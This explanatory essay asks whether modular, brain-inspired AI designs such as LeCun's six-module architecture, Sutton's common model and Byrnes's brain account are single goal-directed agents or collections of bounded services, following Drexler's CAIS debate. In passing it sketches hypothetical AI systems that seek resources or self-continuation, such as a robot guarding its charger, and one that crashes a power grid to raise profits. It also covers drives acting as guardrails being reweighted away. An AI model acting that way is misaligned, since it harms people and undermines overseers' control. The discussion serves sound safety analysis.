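# Brain-inspired modular AI architectures that act as single goal-directed agents

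## Modules, agents and services: the assumption in dispute

A brain-inspired modular architecture is an AI design that copies the brain's division of labour. One part perceives, another predicts what will happen next, another judges how good or bad that would be, and another picks the action. The idea is old, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites a 2016 review that counted 84 "cognitive architectures", programs meant to model much of what the human mind does, 49 of them still under active development. Two more recent versions are Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for a machine with six modules and one built-in cost function, and Steven Byrnes's account of the brain as a large learning system trained by a small innate reward system.

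Whether a modular AI system is a single agent or a collection of tools matters for safety. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their expected effect on some objective. Staying switched on and gaining resources are useful for many different objectives, so agents with different objectives may tend to pursue both, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. A collection of limited tools seems less alarming than such an agent, and people may assume that a modular system is only a collection of tools because it is visibly made of parts.

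### One robot, five parts

A module is a part of a system with its own function and a defined interface to the other parts. In a robot that carries parcels around a hospital, for example, a perception module turns camera pixels into a map of walls, lifts and people. The map is the interface, and the rest of the robot never handles pixels. A second module, the world model, takes the map and a possible action and predicts the result. It might predict that the robot will reach the lift in twenty seconds if it turns left, but will meet the stairs if it goes straight on.

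To prefer the lift, the robot needs a cost as well as predictions. The cost is a number that rises as things get worse. Many researchers speak of reward instead, which is the same evaluation with the opposite sign. A system's objective is the quantity that its choices or training push up or down, and this robot pushes total cost down. Because the world model predicts only a few minutes ahead, the robot also has a critic, a trained module that predicts the cost still to come. Arriving with an almost empty battery adds no cost on arrival, but the critic has learned that it tends to lead to higher cost later. The fifth module is the actor, which proposes actions and selects one.

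Suppose each minute of travel costs 1 and bumping into a person costs 100. The lobby route takes four minutes with a 2% chance of a bump. The service corridor takes seven minutes with no such risk. Then

expected cost of the lobby = 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6

expected cost of the corridor = 7

and the actor sends the robot through the lobby. Now let the hospital raise the cost of a bump to 200. The lobby comes out at 8, and the robot takes the corridor. Nobody touched the perception module, the world model or the actor. One number changed and the whole machine changed course. The robot is a unified agent in the plain sense that its parts jointly serve one objective, whatever their number.

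The hospital could also use much of the same software differently. The perception module could label obstacles for a wheelchair user's phone, and the route planner could print directions for visitors. Each would take a request, return an answer and stop. Each would then be a service, meaning an AI system that performs a defined task with bounded resources and time and has no goal beyond that task. A diagram of the modules would look much the same for both uses.

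### General ability from bounded systems

Drexler makes the fullest case for thinking in terms of services in his report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large pool of systems that each do a job for a client, which may be a person or another program. Together, these systems would have the same range of abilities as a single general machine. Drexler was responding to a scenario described by thinkers from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which one such machine improves itself, surpasses everyone and pursues its own ends.

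His model case is language translation, a task that ends once the system has turned the input text into a translation. Knowing history, geophysics and psychology would improve the translations, and a superhuman translator might know a great deal about all three, but that knowledge would not give it a reason to plan beyond the sentence it is translating.

Drexler argues that a pool of such systems could be general. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, and developing a capability is itself a task. If AI can come to automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, which include interpreting a request, suggesting designs, building, testing, monitoring and upgrading. A pool that includes the service of making new services can therefore meet any demand, though no single member can. No system has to modify itself, since one system builds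 another.

He also argues from specialisation. People learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because neither subject depends much on the other, and he expects machine learning to divide in a similar way. One of his examples is a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of sentences to a few "experts" out of thousands. The experts began alike and came to specialise in different features of language during training.

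That example shows that division of labour is useful, but the specialists arose inside one network as it learned one task. If anything, it is a case of many specialised parts serving a single objective.

Drexler also argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some writers on AI safety inferred that capable systems, singly or together, would behave like single-minded maximisers. Drexler replies that the theorem barely constrains an individual system. A system that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no second choice to conflict with the first. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply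 a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees about individual systems, arguing that such considerations do push AI towards pursuing goals.

Drexler's reply is stronger for groups. There is no canonical way to combine several agents' utilities, and game theory shows that rational agents can settle on one outcome when they would all prefer another. Services can compete for a task, or one can propose while another criticises, an arrangement he later developed into an "open agency" model. A client can also choose between rival services, which is impossible with a single agent. A service that is a fixed function, giving the same output for the same input, cannot bargain with others to form a conspiracy.

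All of this is a good argument that a collection of capable systems need not fuse into one agent. It does not rule out an engineer connecting parts to serve one objective, and the features Drexler relies on are mostly missing from the hospital robot. Its modules do not compete for the job, and no client can switch to a rival of the actor. The perception module has no means of bargaining, and none is needed, because it is designed to help lower the cost.

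### Where the bounds come from

For Drexler, a service stays bounded mainly because its task is bounded. An episode of translation ends, so pursuing long-range subgoals such as acquiring computers would waste effort that brings no benefit before the episode ends. He stresses that instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that practical tasks seldom require such goals.

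Limits on resources and time also help keep a system narrow. If training penalises computation, optimisation removes abilities that do not help with the task. Harder optimisation would therefore make a system narrower, just as designing a vehicle purely for racing makes it a poor bus. Limits on information help because a component cannot pass on what it never received, however obscure its internal code. The training objective should be bounded in space, time and scope, and should penalise side effects. Developers can also stop training and release a fixed version that does not learn any further.

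Drexler lists composing a system from specialists as one of six ways to constrain it from outside, alongside measures such as metering its knowledge and controlling what it retains between tasks. His chapters on structured systems credit modularity with making a system easier to understand, test, predict and upgrade. These advantages help anyone trying to keep a system within bounds, but they do not themselves limit what it does, and Drexler does not claim that they do.

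Drexler comes closest to the stronger claim when he remarks that even in a self-driving car, planning, perception and guidance can be regarded as services to other components. Read alone, that remark would make every module of every robot a service, but nothing would follow about the car as a whole. Drexler describes a system by what it does for a client and leaves open how it works inside, so an argument that infers "service" from a system's internal structure reverses his method. He also notes that an autonomous system may act for no outside client, in which case it is better described in terms of goals and utility functions.

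He also says that services could be combined to implement complex agent behaviours "up to and including those of unitary AGI [artificial general intelligence] systems". He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for study of the conditions under which coupled services start to act like an agent. His example is a learning system that has access to the internet, including other AI services, and aims to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

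The assumption in dispute is that a system with separate, specialised parts therefore behaves like a set of bounded services. It borrows Drexler's vocabulary but is not quite his view. The inference needs a further premise, that each part's task is bounded and that nothing in the system combines those tasks in pursuit of a larger goal. If the hospital robot's cost covers one parcel and ends on delivery, time spent guarding the charging station is wasted. If the cost sums over every parcel for the next ten years, guarding the station may well lower it, even though the robot has the same five modules in both cases. Short running times for the parts do not settle whether the system is bounded, because a planner may run for one second and a motor controller for a hundredth of a second while the loop that calls them continues for as long as there are parcels.

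### Why someone might build the unified agent anyway

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted part of this picture. He thought it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general agent, and that a superintelligence composed of services would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

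The second half depends on whether tasks can be divided among separate services. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see which service would maintain that impression, or how that service would pass it to an essay-writing service. He also pointed out that people reuse most of the same faculties from task to task. If many services need the same faculties, merging those services may be more efficient, and a merged system that picks up new tasks quickly begins to look like the general agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

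Ngo objected to the requirement that humans specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, but he said his arguments did not count against modular AI itself. CAIS needs this requirement because each service must perform a specific, known task. Without it, he wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. I would give this remark more weight than anything else in the exchange, because one would expect it to apply especially to designs modelled on the brain.

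This remark bears more directly on brain-like designs than anything else in the exchange.

Ngo also doubted that a working system of services would stay a mere collection. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The services would then form a consolidated system that makes decisions, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. A related worry is that the overseer, the service that assigns work to all the others, could use every other module to reach a goal if it had one. It would need broad knowledge of the world and very long episodes in which to monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded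 services as well, which again raises the question of whether such a split could compete.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, based his objection on engineering practice. In a passage quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah argued that deep learning has shown that training one system from raw input to final output beats a hand-structured approach wherever it is possible. He said this had happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, and a monolithic agent to overtake them at most tasks later. He also pointed out that being able to stop training is not fully reassuring, because the systems that worry people are the ones that keep learning or planning after release. Brain-inspired planners are among these, since they plan while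 in use.

Drexler's report addresses the point about training. A general system has many inputs and outputs, so it is unclear what training it "end to end" would mean. A system that learns from only one task also misses things. A driving system, for example, will rarely see children chasing balls on roads, so it does better if it can use a model of people that was also learned in places like playgrounds, where this is common. Hanson agreed with Drexler about structure. He thought the real disagreement was over how "lumpy" services will be, meaning whether efficiency favours a few large systems that each cover a wide range of tasks. He argued that critics of large firms have long overestimated how far businesses would merge, and that new programmers make a similar mistake about large unstructured software. Even the best machine-learning systems of the day had plenty of structure, he noted,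 and broader ones would need more.

Since then, general-purpose language models have taken over many jobs that once needed separate programs, such as translation. This supports Ngo and Shah's argument about reuse, but it does not refute Hanson, because developers still combine those models with tools, memory and checks. Hanson's comparison with firms also shows why a system's structure cannot tell us whether it is an agent. A large company can have departments, internal contracts and separate budgets and still manage them all for overall profit.

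### Three ways of being one agent

"Unified" can mean several things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. A system may have one evaluation signal, a single cost or reward used both to rank its options and to train its parts. It may select actions in one place, where rival plans meet and only one reaches the motors. Or its behaviour may be coherent over time. Grace describes this property when she explains "goal-directed" as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

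The hospital robot has all three, but a slightly different system could have some without the others. If twenty robots all try to minimise the same measure, such as the hospital's total lateness, and each chooses its own route, they share an evaluation but may still jam the only lift, because selection happens in twenty places. A single robot could also have two modules, one for deliveries and one for mopping floors, each with its own score, and a switch that gives one of them control each hour. It would take only one action at a time, but it would have no common scale for comparing a late parcel with a dirty floor.

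A system can lack coherence even when its evaluation and selection are both unified. A robot that looks only one second ahead may keep switching between two lifts. If staff reset its cost function every morning, Tuesday's work may undo Monday's. A loose form of coherence can also appear where nothing else is unified. Drexler observes that the world economy gathers resources and improves its technology year after year through local incentives, with nobody in charge. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will.

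None of the three settles how far-reaching a system's goals are. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks agency down into six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Ngo rightly lists scale and coherence separately, because a system can be both unified and bounded. An ordinary chess program, for example, has one evaluation and one point of selection, and it plays coherently until the game is over. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The ordinary program doesn't do this because it can only make chess moves and its objective ends with the game.

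## LeCun's design: six modules and one cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a machine with separate modules for perceiving, predicting, evaluating, remembering, acting and overall control. Its actions should keep a single number low. The position paper, dated 27 June 2022, reports no experiments. LeCun credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work in fields such as control engineering and neuroscience, claims to have originated none of them, and offers a way to combine them.

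LeCun starts from how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast causes a skid. LeCun thinks the teenager learns faster because people have a model of how the world works, built up since infancy, mostly by watching. He wants machines to learn such a model and plan with it. He also set out to design what he calls an autonomous intelligent agent, whose behaviour comes from objectives inside the machine.

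### The modules and their counterparts in the brain

LeCun suggests a rough counterpart in the mammalian brain for each module. The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic, which appear separately here.

| Module | Function | Suggested brain counterpart | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task at hand | Prefrontal areas for executive control and attention | It has to learn, but LeCun gives no method |
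| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex, with some association areas | Yes |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states | Parts of the prefrontal cortex | Yes, mainly by prediction |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is for the agent right now | Reward structures in the basal ganglia, including the amygdala | No |
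| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Prefrontal areas that predict reward | Yes |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Hippocampus | Details left open |
| Actor | Proposes and selects actions | Premotor cortex | Its fast policies are; its planner is a search procedure |

LeCun calls these parallels speculative and says he did not design the architecture as a model of animal brains. They are also coarse, since the prefrontal cortex appears in three rows and neuroscientists usually class the amygdala separately from the basal ganglia. The comparison gives more support for dividing work by function, with a fixed evaluator alongside a large learner, than for any particular boundary between modules.

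The perception module passes on only what matters for the current task, so the hospital robot's map might leave out the colour of the floor. The memory works like a set of editable records. If someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the system changes only its entries for the bottle and the two rooms. LeCun also suggests a smaller, separate model of the agent's own body, since the effect of a motor command on an arm is easier to predict than traffic or weather.

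### Learning to predict

Most of the learning in this machine is self-supervised, which means the correct answers come from the training data itself. The system sees part of a video, predicts what comes next and compares its prediction with the actual footage.

Predicting every pixel would be hopeless, because no model can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun therefore proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the future. One encoder network turns the present input x into a description sx. Another turns the later input y into a description sy. A predictor then tries to get from the first description to the second, and its error is

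error = D(sy, Pred(sx, z))

where D measures how far apart two descriptions are, and z stands for whatever the present cannot reveal about the future. If x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road, the descriptions might hold the car's position and speed but omit the trees at the roadside. The value of z might be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. By trying different values of z, the world model can produce several plausible futures, and the planner can then look for actions with a low average cost, or for actions whose cost varies little between futures.

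Minimising the prediction error alone would fail, because both encoders could output the same constant for every input. The predictions would then have no error but be useless, a failure known as collapse. A similar failure could occur if z had enough capacity to encode the answer. Training therefore favours descriptions that keep as much information about their inputs as possible while remaining predictable, and it penalises information in z.

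None of this involves the cost. The world model learns to predict what will happen, whether or not it is good for the machine. Arguing against the view that reward alone could produce intelligence, LeCun points out that most of his system's parameters learn by predicting observations, so reward plays "a relatively minor role". Keeping prediction separate from the cost also has a practical benefit, since a world model trained only to lower the predicted cost could do so by wrongly predicting good outcomes. He does allow gradients from the cost to reach perception and the world model during learning, but gives no rule for balancing them against accuracy. Although the modules share an objective when the machine decides what to do, each has its own targets during training.

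### Acting by reflex and acting by plan

The machine can act in two ways. LeCun names them Mode-1 and Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2" thinking.

In Mode-1, the perception module encodes the sensor input x as a state, and a policy, which is a trained part of the actor, turns that state straight into an action:

s[0] = Enc(x), a[0] = A(s[0])

If a visitor steps out in front of the hospital robot, the policy can brake at once, without simulating anything or comparing costs. The cost module still scores the state and sends the score to memory. The world model may also predict the next state and correct itself when the robot observes the actual one.

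Mode-2 is planning, and it has seven steps:

1. *Perception.* The perception module encodes the current state, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. *Action proposal.* The actor drafts a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], such as rolling forward, turning left and entering the lift.
3. *Simulation.* The world model predicts the state after each action, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), and feeds each prediction into the next.
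4. *Evaluation.* The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. *Planning.* The actor revises the sequence to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. *Acting.* The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The whole procedure then starts again from a new observation.
7. *Memory.* The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

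Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and they have used models to predict the effects of actions since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the machine learns its world model and much of its cost function. Replanning after each action limits the damage from bad predictions. If a trolley blocks the lift just after the robot has turned left, the next plan takes the trolley into account.

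In step 5 the actor needs to know which changes to the plan would help. LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, which means that the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. Suppose the world model predicts that driving slightly faster would bring the robot to the ward 0.2 minutes sooner and add 0.1 units of battery strain. If a minute of lateness costs 1 and a unit of strain costs 0.5, the change in total cost is

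−0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.15

and the actor raises the speed. The calculation runs backwards from the cost, through the world model, to the action. The robot does not have to drive down the corridor at both speeds to find out which is better. A learner without a world model does have to experiment, because nobody can differentiate a real corridor. Small adjustments are no help with a choice between two lifts, and in such cases the actor can use other methods, such as a tree search through the options.

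Planning ties up the world model for many rounds of simulation, so the design includes a way to turn plans into habits. Once planning has found a good action ǎ[t] for the state s[t], training adjusts the policy A to reduce the difference

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

After enough examples, a single pass through the policy produces roughly the action that planning would have chosen. The policy can also supply the first draft in step 2, which shortens the search when the machine does plan.

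A habit made this way serves the cost indirectly, because it copies what the planner chose under the costs and predictions of the time. If the hospital doubles the cost of bumping into someone, the planner changes its routes immediately, but the habit stays the same until someone retrains it or the configurator adjusts it. The claim that every part serves one objective is therefore truer when the machine plans than when it acts by reflex.

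### Many drives, one number

The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. It adds the output of the intrinsic cost, IC, to that of the critic, which he also calls the trainable cost, TC:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each of the two is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

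Each intrinsic term is a built-in drive. In a robot, terms corresponding to pain, hunger and instinctive fear would rise with excessive force on a limb, a low battery or dangerous heat. Others could make a legged robot prefer standing up, or make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. A curiosity term could send the machine towards situations that its world model predicts badly. LeCun prefers specifying drives to programming each behaviour directly, because a scripted behaviour can fail when conditions change, whereas a machine with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it.

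The drives can conflict, and the weights decide between them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the hospital robot has a parcel to deliver and a battery that is running down. If it delivers now, lateness over the whole plan comes to 1 and battery strain to 6. If it recharges first, lateness comes to 5 and strain to 1. With a weight of 1 on lateness and 0.5 on strain,

deliver now = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4

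recharge first = 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

and the robot delivers. If the configurator changes the weights to 0.5 on lateness and 1 on strain,

deliver now = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 6 = 6.5

recharge first = 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 3.5

and it recharges. With the weight on lateness held at 1, the choice flips once the weight on strain passes 0.8. The two drives favour different plans throughout, but they never have to negotiate. Addition puts them on one scale, and the actor takes the plan with the lower total.

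The critic can change the robot's choice even if those weights stay the same. Suppose it adds 3 to the cost of any plan that ends with an empty battery, as delivering now would. Under the original weights, delivering now then has a cost of 4 + 3 = 7 and recharging first still has a cost of 5.5, so the robot goes to the charger.

To train the critic, the memory keeps records of times, states and intrinsic costs. Training takes a past state, looks up the intrinsic cost some time δ later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the loss

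‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

where τ is the time of the earlier state. If the critic gave a state with 5% battery a score of 1, and the intrinsic cost half an hour later turned out to be 3, the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4, and training moves the critic's score for similar states towards 3. LeCun calls this a simple scenario and mentions richer targets, such as a discounted sum of future costs, in which later costs count for less. Taken literally, his planning formula includes the critic's forecast at every predicted state, so one future flat battery might count several times. Control engineers usually add such a forecast only at the last predicted state, as the robot example does.

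Besides forecasting, the critic lets the configurator set a subgoal through a learned cost, such as a score for whether a nut is on its screw. Training on the loss above would not teach the critic that score, because a loose nut need not lead to any future pain or hunger. LeCun mentions elsewhere that a machine could watch experts, infer what they seem to be optimising and make that part of the critic. This would work, although it would add objectives to the total cost that did not come from the built-in drives. The machine would still minimise a single number, but whether that number tracked its long-run intrinsic cost would depend on what the critic had learned and how heavily the configurator weighted it.

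LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Yet the configurator sets the weights u, and a weight close to zero disables a drive as effectively as deleting it. LeCun acknowledges part of this problem, warning that more complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that act as safety guardrails. He would therefore limit the configurator to simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost and give it more freedom to adjust the critic. His design fixes the list of drives and how each one scores a state, but their relative importance can change from task to task. This can affect whether the machine's choices stay coherent and whether its guardrails hold.

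LeCun also writes that machines of this kind will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. The intrinsic cost would produce something like pain, and the critic would produce something like fear or elation when it anticipates an outcome.

### How an action becomes a cost

A planner that works in steps of a fraction of a second cannot plan a whole morning, because its errors would accumulate and the number of possible sequences would become unmanageable. LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a February post that previewed the design, gives the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead.

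Planning then runs from the top down. In LeCun's two-level version, the upper level searches for abstract actions that minimise the cost of the final state it predicts. These actions are conditions, not motor commands, and the lower level must meet them for the upper level's prediction to come true. A cost module measures the mismatch between each condition and the lower level's predicted state, and the lower level searches for actions that minimise this mismatch.

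For the hospital robot, the upper level might plan to reach the lift by minute two and the ward by minute four. The lower level receives a cost that rises with the robot's distance from the lift at minute two, and it plans wheel movements to reduce that distance. Its cost needs no term for the parcel or the patient. With more levels, each level sets the cost for the one below it in the same way, until the lowest level's actions are motor commands.

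LeCun notes that control theory has long treated an action as a target for the level below. A simple servomechanism, such as the one that holds a robot's wheel at a set angle, can be understood as minimising the squared distance between the actual angle and the target. That cost gets steeper further from the target, so the motor pushes harder when the error is larger. Through a series of such targets, the goal of getting a parcel to a ward can be translated into a voltage. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, have since built a planner of this general kind (*H-JEPA*, 2026), and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes another.

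The upper level gives the lower level the task of getting the robot to the lift because this would lower the cost of the larger plan, and it will create another task as soon as this one ends. Taken alone, the lower level looks much like one of Drexler's services, because its task ends when the robot reaches the lift.

LeCun acknowledges a weakness in this arrangement, which he calls greedy. If the lower level's cost measures only the distance from the lift, the robot may sprint there and drain the battery it needs for the rest of the upper level's plan. He recommends optimising the actions at all levels jointly, so that problems at a lower level can change the higher-level plan. Without joint optimisation, or a share of the intrinsic cost at every level, each level could reduce its own cost while the machine as a whole performed worse.

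### What holds the parts together

The strongest link between the modules is the single total that the cost module outputs. The actor compares plans by that total alone, so perception and prediction affect a deliberate choice only by changing each plan's predicted cost. Gradients add a second link. They trace a change in cost back through the world model to each action in the plan, so during planning the modules work together almost as one large function from actions to cost. A client combining answers from several independent services lacks this second link, because no service provides information about how a slight change in one request would alter the final result.

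The design also has only one world-model engine, which the configurator sets up again for each task. LeCun argues that reusing the hardware saves resources and that sharing one model lets knowledge from one task help with another. For example, a robot that has learned how people move in corridors can use that knowledge whether it is carrying parcels or guiding visitors. However, the machine can plan only one task at a time. He suspects that people can consciously work on only one problem at a time because they also have a single engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

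Ngo doubted that anyone could divide intellectual work among separate services, because so many tasks draw on the same faculties. LeCun reaches a similar view from engineering, and his design uses one world model for all tasks. He rejects a separate world model for each skill because it would waste data and computing power. Separate models would make the machine more like a collection of tools, so his efficiency argument also favors a single agent.

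Several reflexive Mode-1 policies can run at the same time, each specialised for its own tasks, because none of them needs the world model. LeCun says that the configurator adjusts these policies, but he doesn't give the rule that a working machine would need for cases where two of them send different commands to the same wheels.

The agent's ultimate goal is to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run. This goal is never completed unless a designer chooses drives that add no cost once a task, such as delivering a parcel, is done.

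### The unexplained configurator

The other modules depend on the configurator, which LeCun calls "the most mysterious" part of the proposal, though he does describe how it could act on them. If they use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, the configurator could add extra inputs that change how a network processes the rest of its input. It could also direct attention, route signals and set the weights in the cost.

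Given a complex task, the configurator has to find a series of subgoals that the machine can achieve and then set up the cost for each in turn. LeCun explicitly leaves open how it could learn to do this. In February, Meta AI listed how to train the critic and the configurator among the unsolved problems. By June, LeCun had a loss function for the critic but still none for the configurator.

This leaves the case for calling the design a unified agent incomplete. The formulas specify how the machine picks the best plan given a set of weights and a subgoal, but not what objective governs the choice of those weights and subgoals. If the configurator learns to choose settings that lower long-run intrinsic cost, then one objective governs both the settings and the plans. If it follows instructions from a user, the user supplies part of the objective. A poorly trained configurator might do neither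 and just shift the machine from one goal to the next.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, return to the problem of control and propose System M, which oversees one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting. System M monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, and opens or closes the connections between the learning systems and a memory. It might have the machine watch someone else at one moment and practise or replay old experience at another. Its rules do not change during the machine's lifetime. An outer process modelled on evolution would set them by running many simulated lives and selecting for a fitness score that people write by hand.

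That would supply the controller's settings and move the top-level objective into the fitness score. It would require heavy computation, since an entire simulated life yields one data point and Dupoux and colleagues expect the outer process to need millions of them. They call the scheme a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. System M can also send targets and internal rewards to the learning systems, but its main job is to decide when and from what the machine learns. How a controller breaks a hard task into achievable subgoals remains an open question.

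LeCun lists many of the 2022 paper's other gaps. He did not know whether a stack of JEPAs could learn useful abstractions from video, which way of limiting z would work best, or whether gradients would find good plans when a small change in action can cause a sudden jump in cost. These gaps concern how well the machine would work, whereas the question about the configurator also concerns what goals it would pursue.

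### Sutton's common model

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), published a similar list of parts a few months before LeCun. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) looked for what psychology, economics, neuroscience, control theory and AI have in common when they describe a decision maker. He kept only what many of these fields share and left out anything specific to people, animals or a particular task.

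Sutton's model has four components that share a summary of the situation, which he calls the subjective state. *Perception* builds that summary from past observations and actions. A *reactive policy* quickly maps the state to an action, a *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from the state, and a *transition model* predicts the states that different actions would produce. These correspond closely to LeCun's perception module, Mode-1 policy, critic and world model. Like LeCun, Sutton compares his design to Kahneman's two systems, placing the first three components in System 1 and planning with the transition model in System 2.

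Both also reduce the goal to one number added up over time. Sutton explains why a sum of rewards is more general than a target state. It can express the goal of keeping something in good condition, or how much delay is acceptable in return for a safer route, which a target such as "parcel on the ward" cannot.

Sutton and LeCun both want a score that the agent's learning parts cannot rewrite, but they disagree about where it comes from. Sutton places reward formally in the outside world, because it has to come from beyond the agent's direct control. LeCun puts the intrinsic cost inside the machine, as a known function whose gradients the planner can use. He points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the environment replaces the intrinsic cost, so the agent has to discover the function by acting and observing the reward. The disagreement is partly about where to draw the agent's boundary,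 since a battery gauge could count as inside or outside the agent.

The two agents also use planning slightly differently. Sutton's agent uses simulated outcomes to change its reactive policy, which then selects its actions. LeCun's agent can act directly on a plan and turn the plan into a policy later.

Sutton calls this set of parts the common model of the intelligent *agent*, so at least one leading researcher considers a division into perception, policy, value and prediction the normal internal structure of a single goal-directed system. That is good evidence against inferring from such a division that a machine has no overall goal. It is weaker evidence about modular systems in general, because Sutton drew only on fields that already study goal-directed decision makers, and he notes that few actual agents have all four components fully developed. He also left out curiosity, intrinsic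 motivation and subtasks that an agent sets for itself, which he considers important but which too few disciplines accept. The model has no configurator either. It has a single reward signal and nothing that reweights it, so the question of who chooses the weights does not arise.

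## Byrnes's account: a learning system steered by innate rewards

Sutton's decision maker receives its reward from outside, and LeCun's machine needs a designer to write its built-in drives. People are born with drives. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has tried to work out how a small innate part of the brain could turn such drives into the full range of human goals. He first published his series of posts on brain-like AGI in 2022 and announced a revised version in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). Brain-like AGI means an AI that has the abilities of a human mind and learns and thinks on similar principles.

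According to Byrnes, the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns from rewards and plans using a learned model of the world. The reward comes from circuits centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, he argues, and every human desire, including the desire for justice, derives from it directly or indirectly. Much of this is his own hypothesis. He says that neuroscience has no consensus on these questions, and he has traced his central prediction circuit in his head but has not simulated it.

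### The two subsystems

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, divides the brain according to which parts are useful from the start. Byrnes says that a region learns from scratch if its output helps the animal no more often than chance until the region has learned something during the animal's life. Both an artificial neural network with random initial settings and a blank memory stick meet this definition.

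Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, defined broadly to include the hippocampus, and the striatum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. Together they make up about 80% of the brain. The cerebellum adds another 10%. The amygdala also belongs to this subsystem, with part of it grouped with the cortex and part with the striatum. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and he calls it the Steering Subsystem.

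A system that learns from scratch can still have a great deal of innate structure. Genes can specify the learning rules, the wiring between regions and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes would still say that the cortex learns from scratch if it contained 50,000 different innate learning algorithms, because what they learn would come from experience. The steering side can also change in small ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights an animal has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises. This change adjusts a single number, which is very different from building a model of the world out of millions of them.

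### A second set of senses

The two subsystems process sights, tastes and smells separately. For vision, the Learning Subsystem uses the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem uses the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Taste signals go to both the cortex and the medulla, at the base of the brainstem.

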